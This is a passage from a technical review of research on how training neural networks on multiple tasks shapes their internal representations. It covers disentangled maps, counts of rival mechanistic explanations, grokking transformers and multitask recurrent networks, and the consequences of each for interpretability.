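Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, had already found much the same in feedforward networks, which process each input in a single pass. They encoded five latent variables in a representation with about 190 effective dimensions, where each unit responded to particular combinations of the variables' values. A second network received this representation and learned between one and more than ten random classifications, each with a flat boundary in the space of the five variables.

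With one task, the layer before the outputs collapsed to a line, and the position along it gave the task's answer. With two tasks, the layer formed a two-dimensional map of two combinations of the five variables. With ten tasks, the map was nearly complete. Johnston and Fusi measured this by fitting readouts on one half of the latent space and testing them on the other. A classifier for a new task exceeded 90% accuracy once the network had learned eight tasks, and predictions of the variables' exact values exceeded an r² of 0.8 with nine.

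They also made the tasks less convenient. The table shows how many tasks the network had to learn to reach the same two scores.

| Type of task | 90% on a new classification | r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| One answer much more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies to only part of the latent space | 14 | 14 |
| Feedback on only one task per example | 11 | 14 |

Johnston and Fusi explain the result by counting dimensions. If a network's P tasks all depend on the same D latent variables, its answers vary along only about min(P, D) independent directions. Training strengthens the part of the layer's activity that lies along those directions. The map therefore gains roughly one dimension per task until it has D, and further tasks refine it without adding dimensions. In the crowding argument, by contrast, the number of dimensions the network needs keeps growing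 as tasks are added.

The same reasoning implies that the map covers only the variables that the tasks use. If an animal's tasks depend on three of five variables, Johnston and Fusi expect its brain to represent those three in this orderly way and the other two to remain present but tangled.

### Images, and measures that look at single neurons

In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) used three sets of artificial images with known latent variables, such as position, scale and colour. They made ten tasks per set by feeding the latent variables into ten random networks and using the outputs as targets. These tasks were nonlinear, so the theorem does not cover them. They trained a single image-processing network on all ten tasks, with a separate output stage for each, and compared its shared layer with the corresponding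 layer in networks that each learned one task.

Most of the measures check whether individual neurons correspond to individual variables. One of them, the mutual information gap, compares how much information the most informative neuron and the second most informative neuron each carry about a variable. It is close to 1 if a single neuron carries all the information. It averaged about 0.01 for networks with one task and between 0.04 and 0.08 for networks with ten. A more lenient measure rose on all three image sets, from 0.31 to 0.50, from 0.27 to 0.59 and from 0.21 to 0.36.

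Learning ten tasks clearly helped, but on the stricter measure the networks were still very far from having one neuron per variable. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a perfect map that is rotated relative to the neurons would also score badly. The researchers also ran a test that avoids this problem, training a decoder to reconstruct the original image from the shared layer. On images of simple shapes, the decoder's error was 36 for the network with ten tasks and 308 for an untrained network. It was 326 for a network with one task, because learning that task had made the network discard most of what was in the image.

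Some of the gain came from giving each task its own output stage. When one stage produced all ten answers, the representations were less disentangled, though still more disentangled than with one task. The experiment compared only one task with ten, so it doesn't show how the scores change in between.

### When a cue selects the task

The theorem applies to networks that compute all their answers at once. Vafidis and colleagues also tried cueing one task at a time, with two latent variables and two tasks, one that depended on x − y and one that depended on x + y. The map disappeared. For each task, the network kept track of only the relevant combination, and it did so in a separate region of its activation space, so a readout could no longer recover both variables. (Cued tasks can still share parts when the solution to one is a component of another, as happens in recurrent networks trained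 on laboratory tasks.)

By contrast, the network in the last row of Johnston and Fusi's table kept the map. It received feedback on only one task per example, but it had no cue indicating which one, so it still had to compute every answer.

A network can form a map shared across tasks even when a cue tells it which task to do. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the area of the triangle formed by three. Every query named the task and identified the cities by arbitrary numbers, and the networks never saw coordinates. When a network was trained on all seven tasks, its activations were laid out like a map of the world, which was visible in their main directions of variation without a fitted readout.

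The inputs are one likely reason for the difference. Vafidis and colleagues left out the scrambling in their cued experiment, so the network received x and y almost directly and could easily compute a sum or a difference. Park's networks had to learn where each city was, and storing each location once takes less capacity than storing it separately for every task. If this is right, cued tasks will share a map when the latent variables are hard to infer or remember. Neither experiment tested that directly.

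### Do more tasks leave fewer possible solutions?

A broader argument applies even where the theorem does not. The more demands a network must meet, the fewer ways there are to meet them all. Cao and Yamins (2024) call this the contravariance principle, by which harder goals have fewer solutions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) applies it to the number of tasks a network learns, under the name "multitask scaling hypothesis". Its authors, Huh, Cheung and colleagues, expect networks that learn more tasks to have fewer representations available, and they count language modelling as training on many tasks. Their wider hypothesis is that the representations of different large networks are becoming alike, and a smaller choice of representations would help explain why.

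Part of this is true by definition. Any network that can do ten tasks can do the first five of them, so adding tasks can never enlarge the set of solutions. But it may not shrink the set either. For example, the hand-built network that adds and multiplies using the sum S and the difference D can be extended to compute x² + y², and so can the alternative design that multiplies with logarithms, so this task rules out neither.

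A limit on the network's size can rule out the logarithm design. The sum-and-difference design already computes S² and D² to multiply x and y, and x² + y² equals (S² + D²)/2, so it needs only new output weights for the second task. The logarithm design needs extra neurons to turn log x and log y into x² and y², and a small network may not have room for them.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, made the principle precise, and their results also depend on networks having no redundant units. They measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of nonlinear units that a layer must use to perform it. If the activations of two networks match up to a linear transformation in two adjacent layers, then at least a fraction m/d of the units in the earlier layer match one to one, where d is that layer's width. For example, if a task needs at least 80 of the layer's 100 units,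 at least 80% of the units must match. They also prove that, for networks without redundant units, a match at the final layer almost always extends back through the earlier ones.

The number of tasks doesn't appear in these theorems. Adding the task of computing x² + y² to the sum-and-difference network requires no new nonlinear units, so it leaves m unchanged. Yamins and Nayebi also leave open whether real networks are close to minimal. Their one-to-one matching does not hold in the residual stream of transformers. Even units that match could be polysemantic in both networks.

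Park's experiments with cities are a controlled test of the multitask scaling hypothesis. Networks that learned one task had very different internal geometries depending on the task. The distance task produced thread-like structures, and a task about compass directions produced separate fragments. Park compared networks that had no task in common, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation. The average score was clearly higher for networks trained on two tasks than for networks trained on one. In most of the layers Park examined, it levelled off at about 0.85, and a third task made little difference. Networks failed to learn to decide whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but they learned it alongside any other task.

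This supports the hypothesis for tasks that all depend on the same two coordinates, but we cannot infer from it what would happen with unrelated tasks. If networks converge on similar representations, fewer rival explanations fit the same behaviour, and an explanation of one network is more likely to hold for another. That explanation could still be very long, because similar representations are not necessarily simple.

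### A tidy map may not be the whole representation

Kumar, Clune and colleagues doubt that better performance brings better internal organization. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), they propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network splits information about one thing into separate, partly redundant pieces. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent influence one another. They also argue that studying neurons singly or in small groups can hide the problem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the point in terms of interventions, arguing that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still respond differently when someone changes part of them.

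The theorem does not rule this out. It guarantees that the latent variables can be read from the activations, but a network could contain both a good representation of them and a messier set of partial copies that some tasks depend on. A linear readout would detect only the good representation.

After training a network on seven tasks, Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and trained the network further on examples that included them. If every task relied on the same map, learning the new cities' locations through one task should have let the network use them in all the others. Further training on the angle task had this effect, but training on the distance task helped only with distances.

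Park expected further training on two tasks to work at least as well as training on the better of the two, but pairs that included distance did worse. After training on those pairs, a readout fitted on the original cities misplaced the new Atlantic cities by nearly ten times as much as after training on pairs without distance. A network that had learned the Atlantic cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location didn't cause the errors. Park interprets this to mean that further training on distance stored the new cities in directions that the readout didn't detect. The evidence for this interpretation is correlational, but it does show that a network with a clean map doesn't necessarily use that map when it learns something new.

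### When the number of variables grows too

The experiments with known latent variables used only a few, and most of the tasks depended on them simply. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that language models may fit the theorem's setting, because they assign a probability to every possible next token and the right probabilities depend on the meaning of the text. The comparison is loose, because nobody has a list of the latent variables behind text and we don't know whether the boundaries between likely and unlikely tokens are flat in the space of those variables.

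The number of variables matters even more. If D is fixed, tasks beyond the first D need no extra dimensions. But if each task depends on its own variable, D rises with P, and min(P, D) equals P. A hundred tasks then need a hundred dimensions, and features that each serve only one task crowd the network again. The theorem and the crowding argument are compatible because they make opposite assumptions about how much the tasks have in common.

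Johnston and Fusi also studied tasks with almost nothing in common. They cut the latent space into a grid and assigned each cell a random yes or no. The answer to one of these tasks gives almost no information about the answer to another, so P grid tasks need close to P dimensions. A network that learned only grid tasks did not form a good map of the latent variables.

They then trained networks on a mixture of 15 ordinary tasks and increasing numbers of grid tasks. The map became somewhat less regular but was still strong with more than 45 grid tasks. They attribute this to the ordinary tasks all reinforcing the same few dimensions, while each grid task adds a small component of its own. A readout fitted to the latent variables describes only the shared dimensions and misses the separate components, which grow in number as grid tasks are added.

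## Experiments that add tasks one at a time to very small networks

The most direct way to find out how extra tasks affect a network is to train networks of the same size on one, two, or three tasks and examine their internals. Two lines of work do this with very small networks. One counts the explanations that fit each network, and the other tracks how the weights change during training.

### Listing every explanation of a logic gate

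Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether more than one mechanistic explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. They trained networks with two hidden layers to compute logic gates, such as XOR, which take two bits (each 0 or 1) and return one. XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The networks had only a few neurons per layer, so a computer could check the candidate explanations more or less exhaustively.

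The researchers searched in two ways, modelled on the two main strategies for explaining larger networks.

The circuit-first search deletes some neurons and connections, runs what remains as a separate network, and keeps it as a "perfect" circuit if every answer is still correct. It then goes through the circuit layer by layer, looking for a logic gate that describes each neuron. It picks a cutoff, treats activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0, and checks which gates would turn the previous layer's bits into that neuron's bits.

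The algorithm-first search starts from a formula, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" for XOR, and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test whether a neuron holds "A or B", the researchers run the network on one input, record the neuron's activation, and insert it while the network runs on another input. If the neuron holds "A or B", the output should change exactly as the formula predicts. The match is perfect if this works for every pair of inputs.

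In one XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations of a network that computes one gate. The algorithm-first search tested two formulas on the same network and found 159 perfect ways to place them in the network, including at least one for each formula.

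Many of these explanations differ only slightly. In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, two of the formulas that fit use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron stands for "A and B" or for its negation. Some of the circuit-first readings differ only in how a gate would treat a combination of inputs that can never occur. A person would probably count such pairs as one explanation. Others are real alternatives. In the same network, either of two first-layer neurons could represent "A or B". The totals are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for measuring how confused an interpreter would be.

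### More gates, fewer explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer on between one and six logic gates. Each network computed all its gates at once from the same two inputs, with one output neuron per gate. The number of valid explanations per gate fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, and both search methods showed this decline. Beyond four gates, the number did not change significantly.

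The decline may have stopped at four gates because of how the gates were chosen. The researchers drew them from a list of eight, made up of four gates and their negations. Any five gates from this list include at least one gate and its negation, and a network can negate an answer just by flipping the signs of its output weights. Going from one gate to four adds about two gates on average that are neither repeats nor negations of earlier ones, while going from four to six adds less than one.

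The tasks also overlap about as much as tasks can. If a and b are the two bits, "a and b" equals ReLU(a + b − 1), and every other gate is a weighted sum of a, b and that feature. For example, "a or b" is a + b minus the feature, and XOR is a + b minus twice the feature. A network that has learned the feature can therefore compute all eight gates by using different output weights for each, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each new task needed its own features.

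The decline fits the contravariance principle and resembles the convergence that Park found with the tasks about cities. Méloux and colleagues had expected it because they thought a network with more to do would use its neurons more efficiently and perhaps rely on fewer of them for each gate. They did not test whether this was the cause.

Network size had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. For networks trained on one gate, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of a formula, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. A wider layer has more spare neurons, which give the search more ways to build the same gate. General models differ from narrow ones in both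 size and task count, so we can't tell from these results whether a general model has more or fewer rival explanations per task.

### Fewer explanations are not necessarily easier ones

The number of possible explanations measures ambiguity, and a network can become less ambiguous while becoming harder to separate into parts. For example, an extra task may leave a small network no room for the hand-built design that multiplies using logarithms. The number of explanations then falls from two to one, but the remaining one is the entangled sum-and-difference design.

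Something similar could have happened with the logic gates. If four gates need all three neurons in a layer, there are no spare copies, and each neuron may be used for several gates. Méloux and colleagues counted explanations for each gate separately and did not report how much the circuits for different gates overlapped. Their counts also don't reflect how long the explanations were.

In one of their side experiments, adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The total rose even though there were fewer circuits, which shows that it depends only loosely on any single property of a network.

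To keep the enumeration manageable, the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components, so their counts are lower bounds. The circuit-first search also required each logic gate to sit in a single neuron, so it missed gates spread over several. The medians for different sizes exclude networks in which the search found no valid explanation.

The 30% cutoff probably didn't cause the number of circuits to fall as tasks were added. If the cutoff applies to the whole network, a circuit for one gate in a four-gate network already meets it by leaving out the other three outputs. Adding gates should then have increased the number of circuits the search accepted.

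A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones also had rival explanations. An exhaustive search of just its last few layers, which had three neurons each, found 3,209 valid circuits. This network also learned only one task, so the result doesn't show how the number of tasks matters, but it suggests that the ambiguity is not limited to logic gates.

### One, two or three arithmetic operations

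Xu trained transformers with about 300,000 weights to compute the sum and product of two numbers modulo 97, and in some cases x² + y² as well. They learned from half of the possible pairs of numbers. The transformers showed grokking, which means they memorized the training examples first and only much later, and rather suddenly, started getting new examples right. None of them generalized without weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights.

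The networks learned to generalize to new examples at different times for different tasks. With two tasks, multiplication usually came slightly before addition. With three tasks and the strongest weight decay, multiplication came first, then x² + y², then addition, in all three repetitions. In one repetition, accuracy on new examples reached 90% after 17,900 training steps for multiplication, 24,800 for x² + y² and 30,500 for addition. Xu suggests that x² + y² follows multiplication because the two share some structure. With weaker weight decay, the order was much less regular and x² + y² often came last, so the order seems to depend on the training conditions as well as the tasks.

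The table compares networks with different task counts. The training times are for the strongest weight decay.

| | One task | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until a task generalized | 2,000–3,700 | 9,700–16,100 | 12,300–30,500 |
| Share of attention-weight movement along the main direction | 70–94% | 55–77% | 49–65% |
| Average number of directions needed to rebuild the network | – | 5.0–8.3 | 4.3–6.3 |

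To calculate the shares in the second row, Xu saved each network's weights at intervals during training and treated each saved set as a point in a space with one axis per weight. The main direction accounts for the most movement along the path these points trace, and its share of that movement falls as tasks are added. Xu interprets this to mean that each task's circuit needs some additional directions.

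That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The ranges overlap and cover only the attention weights. When Xu included all the weights, the main direction still accounted for about 89% to 94% of the movement with three tasks. A high share also doesn't indicate a tidy solution. Networks that trained on three tasks without weight decay, and so only memorized their examples, had higher shares (about 70% to 80%) than those that generalized.

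The third row shows the opposite pattern. Xu rebuilt the final network from only its first few main directions and counted how many were needed for every task to exceed 90% accuracy. Networks with three tasks needed fewer directions than networks with two at four of the five weight-decay settings. Xu proposes that extra tasks constrain the solution and pack it more tightly, which resembles the argument that more tasks leave fewer solutions. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu says the number of directions needed rises with task count, but the results for individual networks mostly contradict this. In any case, two or three tasks are too few to establish a trend.

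### Weights that resist compression

Xu tried several ways to isolate a small set of important weights that stored each operation in networks trained on two tasks. Such a set would let an interpreter ignore the other weights, but every attempt failed. Keeping only the largest half of the weight changes, which made up 99.3% of the total squared change, reduced accuracy to chance. Reducing each weight matrix to half its full rank (half as many independent components) did the same. Even scaling all the changes up or down by 5% reduced accuracy to around 1%.

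The companion paper *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) extends these tests to networks with up to 2.2 million weights, always with three tasks. When Xu compressed each matrix in the body, which the tasks share, to 64 components and left the output heads alone, accuracy ranged from about 3% to 87%. It was generally lowest in networks trained with strong weight decay. When Xu compressed the output heads to the same degree, accuracy stayed above 99%.

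The experiments don't show that learning several tasks made the weights incompressible. The companion paper keeps the number of tasks at three, and Xu compares its networks with ordinary deep networks, which often still work after pruning. A network that learned only addition might be just as fragile. Learning time might also matter, since weight decay has longer to reshape a network that takes longer to generalize.

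### Tasks that look separate or entangled depending on the ablation

The companion paper also tested whether one operation could be damaged without harming the others. For each task, Xu found the ten directions in weight space that the task's training error was most sensitive to and removed them from the trained weights. Removing addition's directions lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by about one point at most. The result was similar across all three network sizes and five levels of weight decay.

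A different ablation on the same networks gave the opposite result. Removing any one of the first three main directions of the training path damaged all three tasks. An investigator would therefore conclude that the tasks were thoroughly entangled or that they were separate, depending on whether they tried only this ablation or only removed the task-specific directions.

Xu reconciles the two results by saying that the tasks are separate in the network's activations but entangled in its weights. This doesn't quite match the procedure, because both ablations change weights. A simpler reading is that the tasks depend on a large shared structure and each also has some sensitive directions of its own. The selective ablation only partly broke addition, so it doesn't show that addition can be removed completely without losing the other tasks.

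Even a clean separation of this kind would reveal little about neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, chose directions that separated pairs of functions in image and language models, such as a picture's content and its style, but overlapping sets of neurons contributed to both functions.

### Does one operation reuse another's features?

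The three operations are related by the identity x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, so a network that can already add and multiply could compute x² + y² from the sum and the product. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, looked for signs of this in the wave frequencies that such networks use.

Xu nudged the attention weights along each of the directions in which they were changing most, and recorded how strongly the network's activations responded for every pair of inputs. For a network trained on addition, the response rose and fell with x + y, mainly at frequencies 25 and 26. For a network trained only on x² + y², the strongest frequency was 17, and frequency 26 accounted for 9% of the pattern. When a network learned all three tasks together, frequency 26 became the strongest in the x² + y² pattern, accounting for 20% of it.

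This suggests feature sharing, which would not have been visible in separate networks. The sharing is partial, since even combinations of addition-like and multiplication-like waves explained only about 16% of the response for x² + y². Xu also added both of the other operations at once, so the experiment does not show which of them the frequency came from. Xu leaves adding them separately to future work.

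Standard interpretability tools did not detect the same directions of change. The directions' weights were spread almost evenly across attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a transformer). When Xu used sparse autoencoders, pairs of these directions affected no more dictionary entries in common than random pairs did. Xu concludes that the structure lies in how the response varies across inputs, so it is easy to miss when looking at heads or dictionary entries separately. To find it, Xu had to know in advance which waves suit modular arithmetic, and nobody has an equivalent list for language.

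Xu measured only the geometry of training and weights, not what individual neurons respond to. Neurons could therefore have become more or less polysemantic, or stayed the same, as the number of tasks rose from one to three.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train networks of fixed size on increasing numbers of tasks and measure how many unrelated features each neuron responds to. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this for clearly distinct tasks, although several come close.

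Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) covered the widest range of task counts in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*. They trained small networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about integers, such as adding them or reversing their digits, and separately on properties of permutations (orderings of a list). They then fitted linear readouts to predict properties that the networks had never learned. In transformers trained on integers, the share of variance that these readouts explained rose steadily from 0.20 with one task to 0.37 with sixteen. For permutations, it rose from 0.21 with one task to 0.31 with eight, then levelled off. An untrained network scored 0.215, so learning a single property had not made the others easier to read.

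That agrees with the experiments on shared latent variables, but simpler feedforward networks trained on integers showed no such rise, and Meng and colleagues don't know why. They kept the total amount of training fixed, so networks with more tasks also received less training on each one.

Which tasks a network learned sometimes mattered more than how many. Transformers were given 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one. A transformer already trained on eight tasks was then right 72% of the time, while one trained on four was almost never right. The eight tasks included finding the next number, and leaving that task out reduced accuracy to 17%. A transformer trained on sixteen tasks, including all of the original eight, was right only 21% of the time.

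*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trains small networks on data from 1, 2, 10 or 50 clusters, where a different direction in the input predicts the answer in each cluster. Each neuron's score is the share of its activation energy that comes from the cluster it specializes in. If we treat the clusters as tasks, this comes close to measuring how the number of tasks affects interpretability. However, a neuron that responds equally to every cluster scores 1 when there is one cluster and 0.02 when there are fifty, so raw scores would tend to fall as clusters are added even if neurons' selectivity did not change. A neuron could also score 1 by responding to only one cluster, yet still mix several features within that cluster.

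A measure of superposition is available too. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, run a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each dictionary entry's share p of the total activation. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ p log p)

F equals the number of entries if they are all used equally and is smaller if a few dominate. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives effective features per neuron, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks, including some that learned three parity tasks at once, had values of about 1 or less, even when they were narrow. The value also dropped sharply when a network grokked.

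Bereska and colleagues think superposition was absent because the inputs to these tasks aren't sparse. If so, Xu's networks may be poorly suited to detecting crowding, because they compute every answer for every input and the features of different tasks are active together.

Using this measure to compare task counts would require some care. In the earlier worked example, all tasks shared 20 features and each had 10 of its own. If the network performs one task at a time and every feature is equally strong when active, F is 30 times the cube root of the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, F is about 139, although the layer represents 1,020 features, because features that only one task uses are rarely active and each adds little to F. A layer of 1,000 neurons would therefore appear mostly empty even though it had too few neurons to give each feature its own.

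## Recurrent networks trained on up to twenty cognitive tasks

To learn how one area of the brain can support many abilities, neuroscientists have trained single recurrent networks on as many as 20 tasks, with a cue indicating which task to do. The tasks, such as remembering a direction and then looking that way, come from experiments with animals. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained networks on 20 tasks and measured which tasks each unit (artificial neuron) took part in. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) then worked out how similar networks perform 15 of these tasks. Unlike the tasks in the arithmetic experiments, these have several steps, and two tasks can share some steps but not others.

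### Clusters of units that serve several tasks

The networks that Yang and colleagues analysed most closely had 256 recurrent units. Each stimulus was a direction on a circle, presented through one or both of two input channels, called modalities. In a "go" task, the network had to respond in the direction of the stimulus, and in an "anti" task, in the opposite direction. In a decision task, it had to pick the stronger of two stimuli, and in a matching task, it had to compare two successive stimuli. Several tasks had versions with a delay.

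To see how each unit contributed, Yang and colleagues calculated its "task variance". They ran the network on one task with many different stimuli and no noise, and measured how much the unit's activity varied across stimuli. A unit that responds the same way to every stimulus scores zero on that task. The score measures how much a unit is involved in a task but not what it represents, so two units that prefer opposite directions can have the same score.

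In the example network, the units fell into about 15 clusters with similar scores across the 20 tasks. Most clusters served a step that several tasks shared, rather than a single task. For example, one cluster served the anti tasks, and two others served decisions about stimuli in the first and second modality. Ablating a cluster mainly damaged the tasks that used its step. An interpreter could therefore remove the anti step from all the anti tasks in this network, but couldn't remove one anti task without harming the others.

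For any two tasks A and B, Yang and colleagues also compared a unit's two scores:

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

The result is 1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. They applied this to a pair of decision tasks with identical stimuli, where the cue determines which modality to use and which to ignore. Most units fell into three groups, one for each task and one that both tasks used. Ablating the first task's group destroyed performance on that task but not on the other decision tasks, while ablating the shared group impaired performance on all of them.

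The weights explained this result. Each task's own group received strong input from the modality that the task needed, and the cue for the other task suppressed that group. Both groups fed into the shared group, which made the decision. Yang and colleagues could draw a simple wiring diagram for two tasks inside a network that also performed 18 others. They point out that this kind of analysis relies on clusters, which not every network had.

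### One, two and fifteen tasks

Driscoll and colleagues analysed their networks through fixed points. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that doesn't change as long as the inputs stay the same. It is stable if nearby patterns move towards it and unstable if some move away. For example, suppose a unit's next value is tanh(2h), where h is its current value and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The unit has an unstable fixed point at 0 and stable ones at about 0.96 and −0.96. If it starts at 0.1, it climbs to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64 and settles near 0.96, and if it starts at −0.1, it settles near −0.96. The unit therefore stores the sign of its starting value.

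A ring attractor is a circle of fixed points. Activity that leaves the circle returns to it, and activity on the circle stays in place, so its position can store a direction after the stimulus has gone.

Driscoll and colleagues first trained networks on a single task, remembering a direction and responding in that direction when a signal to wait disappeared. During the wait, the network's activity settled on a ring where its position did not affect the output, so the network remembered the direction without responding. When the signal disappeared, the ring tilted and the position on it began to affect the output. To check that this was one ring and not two, the researchers changed the input from its value during the wait to its value afterward in 20 small steps, and they found a ring at every step.

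They then added a second task, in which the network had to remember the direction and respond in the opposite one. The network used different fixed points for the two tasks while the stimulus was present, but afterwards it held the memory for both on the same ring, where position represented the coming response. A stimulus at 40 degrees in the second task therefore led to roughly the same place on the ring as a stimulus at 220 degrees in the first.

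With 15 tasks, the researchers found several such reusable structures, which they call dynamical motifs. Many tasks that involved remembering a direction used the same ring. Two tasks required only a direction's category, meaning which half of the circle it was in, and shared a pair of stable points instead. Three tasks had at least one step that shared little with any other task. One of these required an immediate response away from the stimulus, and the other two required checking whether two directions were identical or opposite.

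Ablating clusters had effects that the motifs could explain. When the researchers ablated a cluster that was active during delayed responses, the ring no longer tilted towards the outputs, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. Ablating a cluster for the anti step barely changed the fixed points in tasks without that step. However, the boundaries between clusters were partly arbitrary, and the researchers combined neighbouring clusters for two of the six ablations they presented.

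The motifs also made some new tasks easy to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on only two tasks, one with the anti step and one with the memory step. They then froze all the weights and trained only a new cue for the task that combines these steps. These networks learned the combined task about as quickly as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned the anti step learned it more slowly and less reliably.

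Yang and colleagues found that their network could perform some tasks when given a combination of other tasks' cues, without training on that combination. It performed a delayed anti task when they activated the cues for "anti" and "delayed go" and gave the cue for "go" a negative value. The same arithmetic failed for the matching tasks, so adding and subtracting cues did not capture every relationship between tasks.

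Sharing also occurs in networks that learn from rewards. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 networks on five tasks that involved choosing between goods. In the tasks with two options, activity occupied about two dimensions, one for the value of the chosen option and one for the choice itself. In the task with three options, it occupied about three. The dimensions therefore depended on what a choice required, and four of the five tasks could use the same two. Many units still responded to a mix of variables, although a small group responded almost exclusively to one.

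### Clusters can exist without lining up with units

Yang and colleagues trained networks with 256 combinations of settings to find out when clusters form. They varied the activation function (the simple function each unit applies to its input), the architecture, the starting weights and the penalties on large weights and high activity. The networks that learned all 20 tasks had from 2 to 30 clusters, the lowest and highest numbers the method allowed.

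The activation function mattered most. More than 80% of networks with ReLU or softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or a version of it that cuts off negative values, had only two. All these networks performed the same tasks, so nobody could have predicted from the number of tasks alone whether their units would specialize.

Driscoll and colleagues found that tanh networks had similar clusters after all, but in directions that didn't line up with individual units. Their explanation is that networks use perpendicular directions for computations that might interfere with each other, and the activation function affects which perpendicular directions are available. Tanh units can have negative activity, so two patterns can be perpendicular even when they use the same units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. If activity can't be negative, two patterns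 are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both. Penalizing high activity strengthens the tendency to use separate units.

This is again the difference between mixed neurons and clean directions. Scoring single units would make the tanh network look much harder to interpret, although its tasks shared and separated in much the same way. But the explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. Driscoll and colleagues report that networks without negative activity had units that took part in few steps, whereas most of Yang's networks with the cut-off version of tanh formed only two clusters. The two studies used different scores and penalties, which may explain the disagreement.

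### Sharing in networks with room to spare

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether tasks share motifs, such as a ring, only because a small network lacks room for separate ones. They trained networks nearly ten times as large, without noise, and the tasks still shared motifs. They concluded that limited resources were not the cause, and suggested that tasks share motifs because they have steps in common, and perhaps partly because of the way training proceeds.

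Turner and Barak offer a more detailed explanation in their 2023 conference paper, *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*. They gave every task its own input and output channels, so nothing in the design forced tasks to share. Each task required the network to remember one of two values, remember a continuous value, or produce an oscillation. They then varied what the network had to do with the outputs of tasks that weren't running.

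When training ignored the other outputs, pairs of tasks used the same attractor or neighbouring ones, and in nearly all these networks a linear classifier could not identify the current task from the activity. When the other outputs had to be zero, the attractors separated. A simple count shows that this requirement explains much of the separation. Suppose each of T tasks requires remembering one bit, as +1 or −1.

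| | Other outputs ignored | Other outputs must be zero | All tasks run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest stable states needed | 2 | 2T | 2ᵀ |
| With six tasks | 2 | 12 | 64 |
| Fewest independent directions needed | 1 | T | T |

If training ignores the other outputs, every task can use the same two states. If the other outputs must be zero, the state also has to identify the task. If all tasks run at once, the network must have a state for every combination of bits. Turner and Barak trained networks on two to six tasks of this kind and counted the directions in which activity moved away from zero. The count stayed at one when training ignored the other outputs and grew with the number of tasks in the other two conditions.

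This doesn't explain why a network with spare capacity uses the minimum. Turner and Barak trace that to the order in which attractors form. At first, all activity decays to zero. Training eventually creates a stable state somewhere else, and activity from every task then flows towards it. If the network can produce the right answers from that state, the error falls and nothing pushes training to create another attractor. They observed this in very simple networks, where each new attractor appeared at about the same time as a drop in error.

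Turner and Barak's explanation also implies that a shared attractor can have features that come from tasks the network isn't currently performing. They suggest that activity might oscillate during a task with a constant output because another task needs the oscillation. Someone who studied only the constant-output task would then look for a purpose that the oscillation doesn't have in that task.

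### The order of training

Yang and colleagues usually mixed all the tasks together during training, but animals tend to learn tasks one after another. When a network learns this way, later tasks often overwrite earlier ones, so the researchers penalized changes to weights that earlier tasks depended on. The two decision tasks with identical stimuli came last. Most units then took part in both tasks to a similar degree, whereas mixed training had produced three distinct groups of units. Recordings from monkeys that had learned a similar pair of tasks were closer to the sequentially trained networks than to those trained on all the tasks together.

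Units probably became more mixed because the network had less freedom to reorganize itself for the new tasks. Learning tasks in sequence does not by itself explain the mixing, since the networks learned these two decision tasks together even in the sequential experiment, and the three groups were still distinct without the protective technique. Units also became mixed when the researchers simply prevented some of the weights from changing.

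Turner and Barak also took networks that had learned separate attractors and continued training them in the condition that normally produces shared ones. The attractors stayed separate, even with added noise. Two networks that learn the same tasks and finish training under the same conditions can therefore still differ in whether their tasks share attractors, depending on their earlier training.

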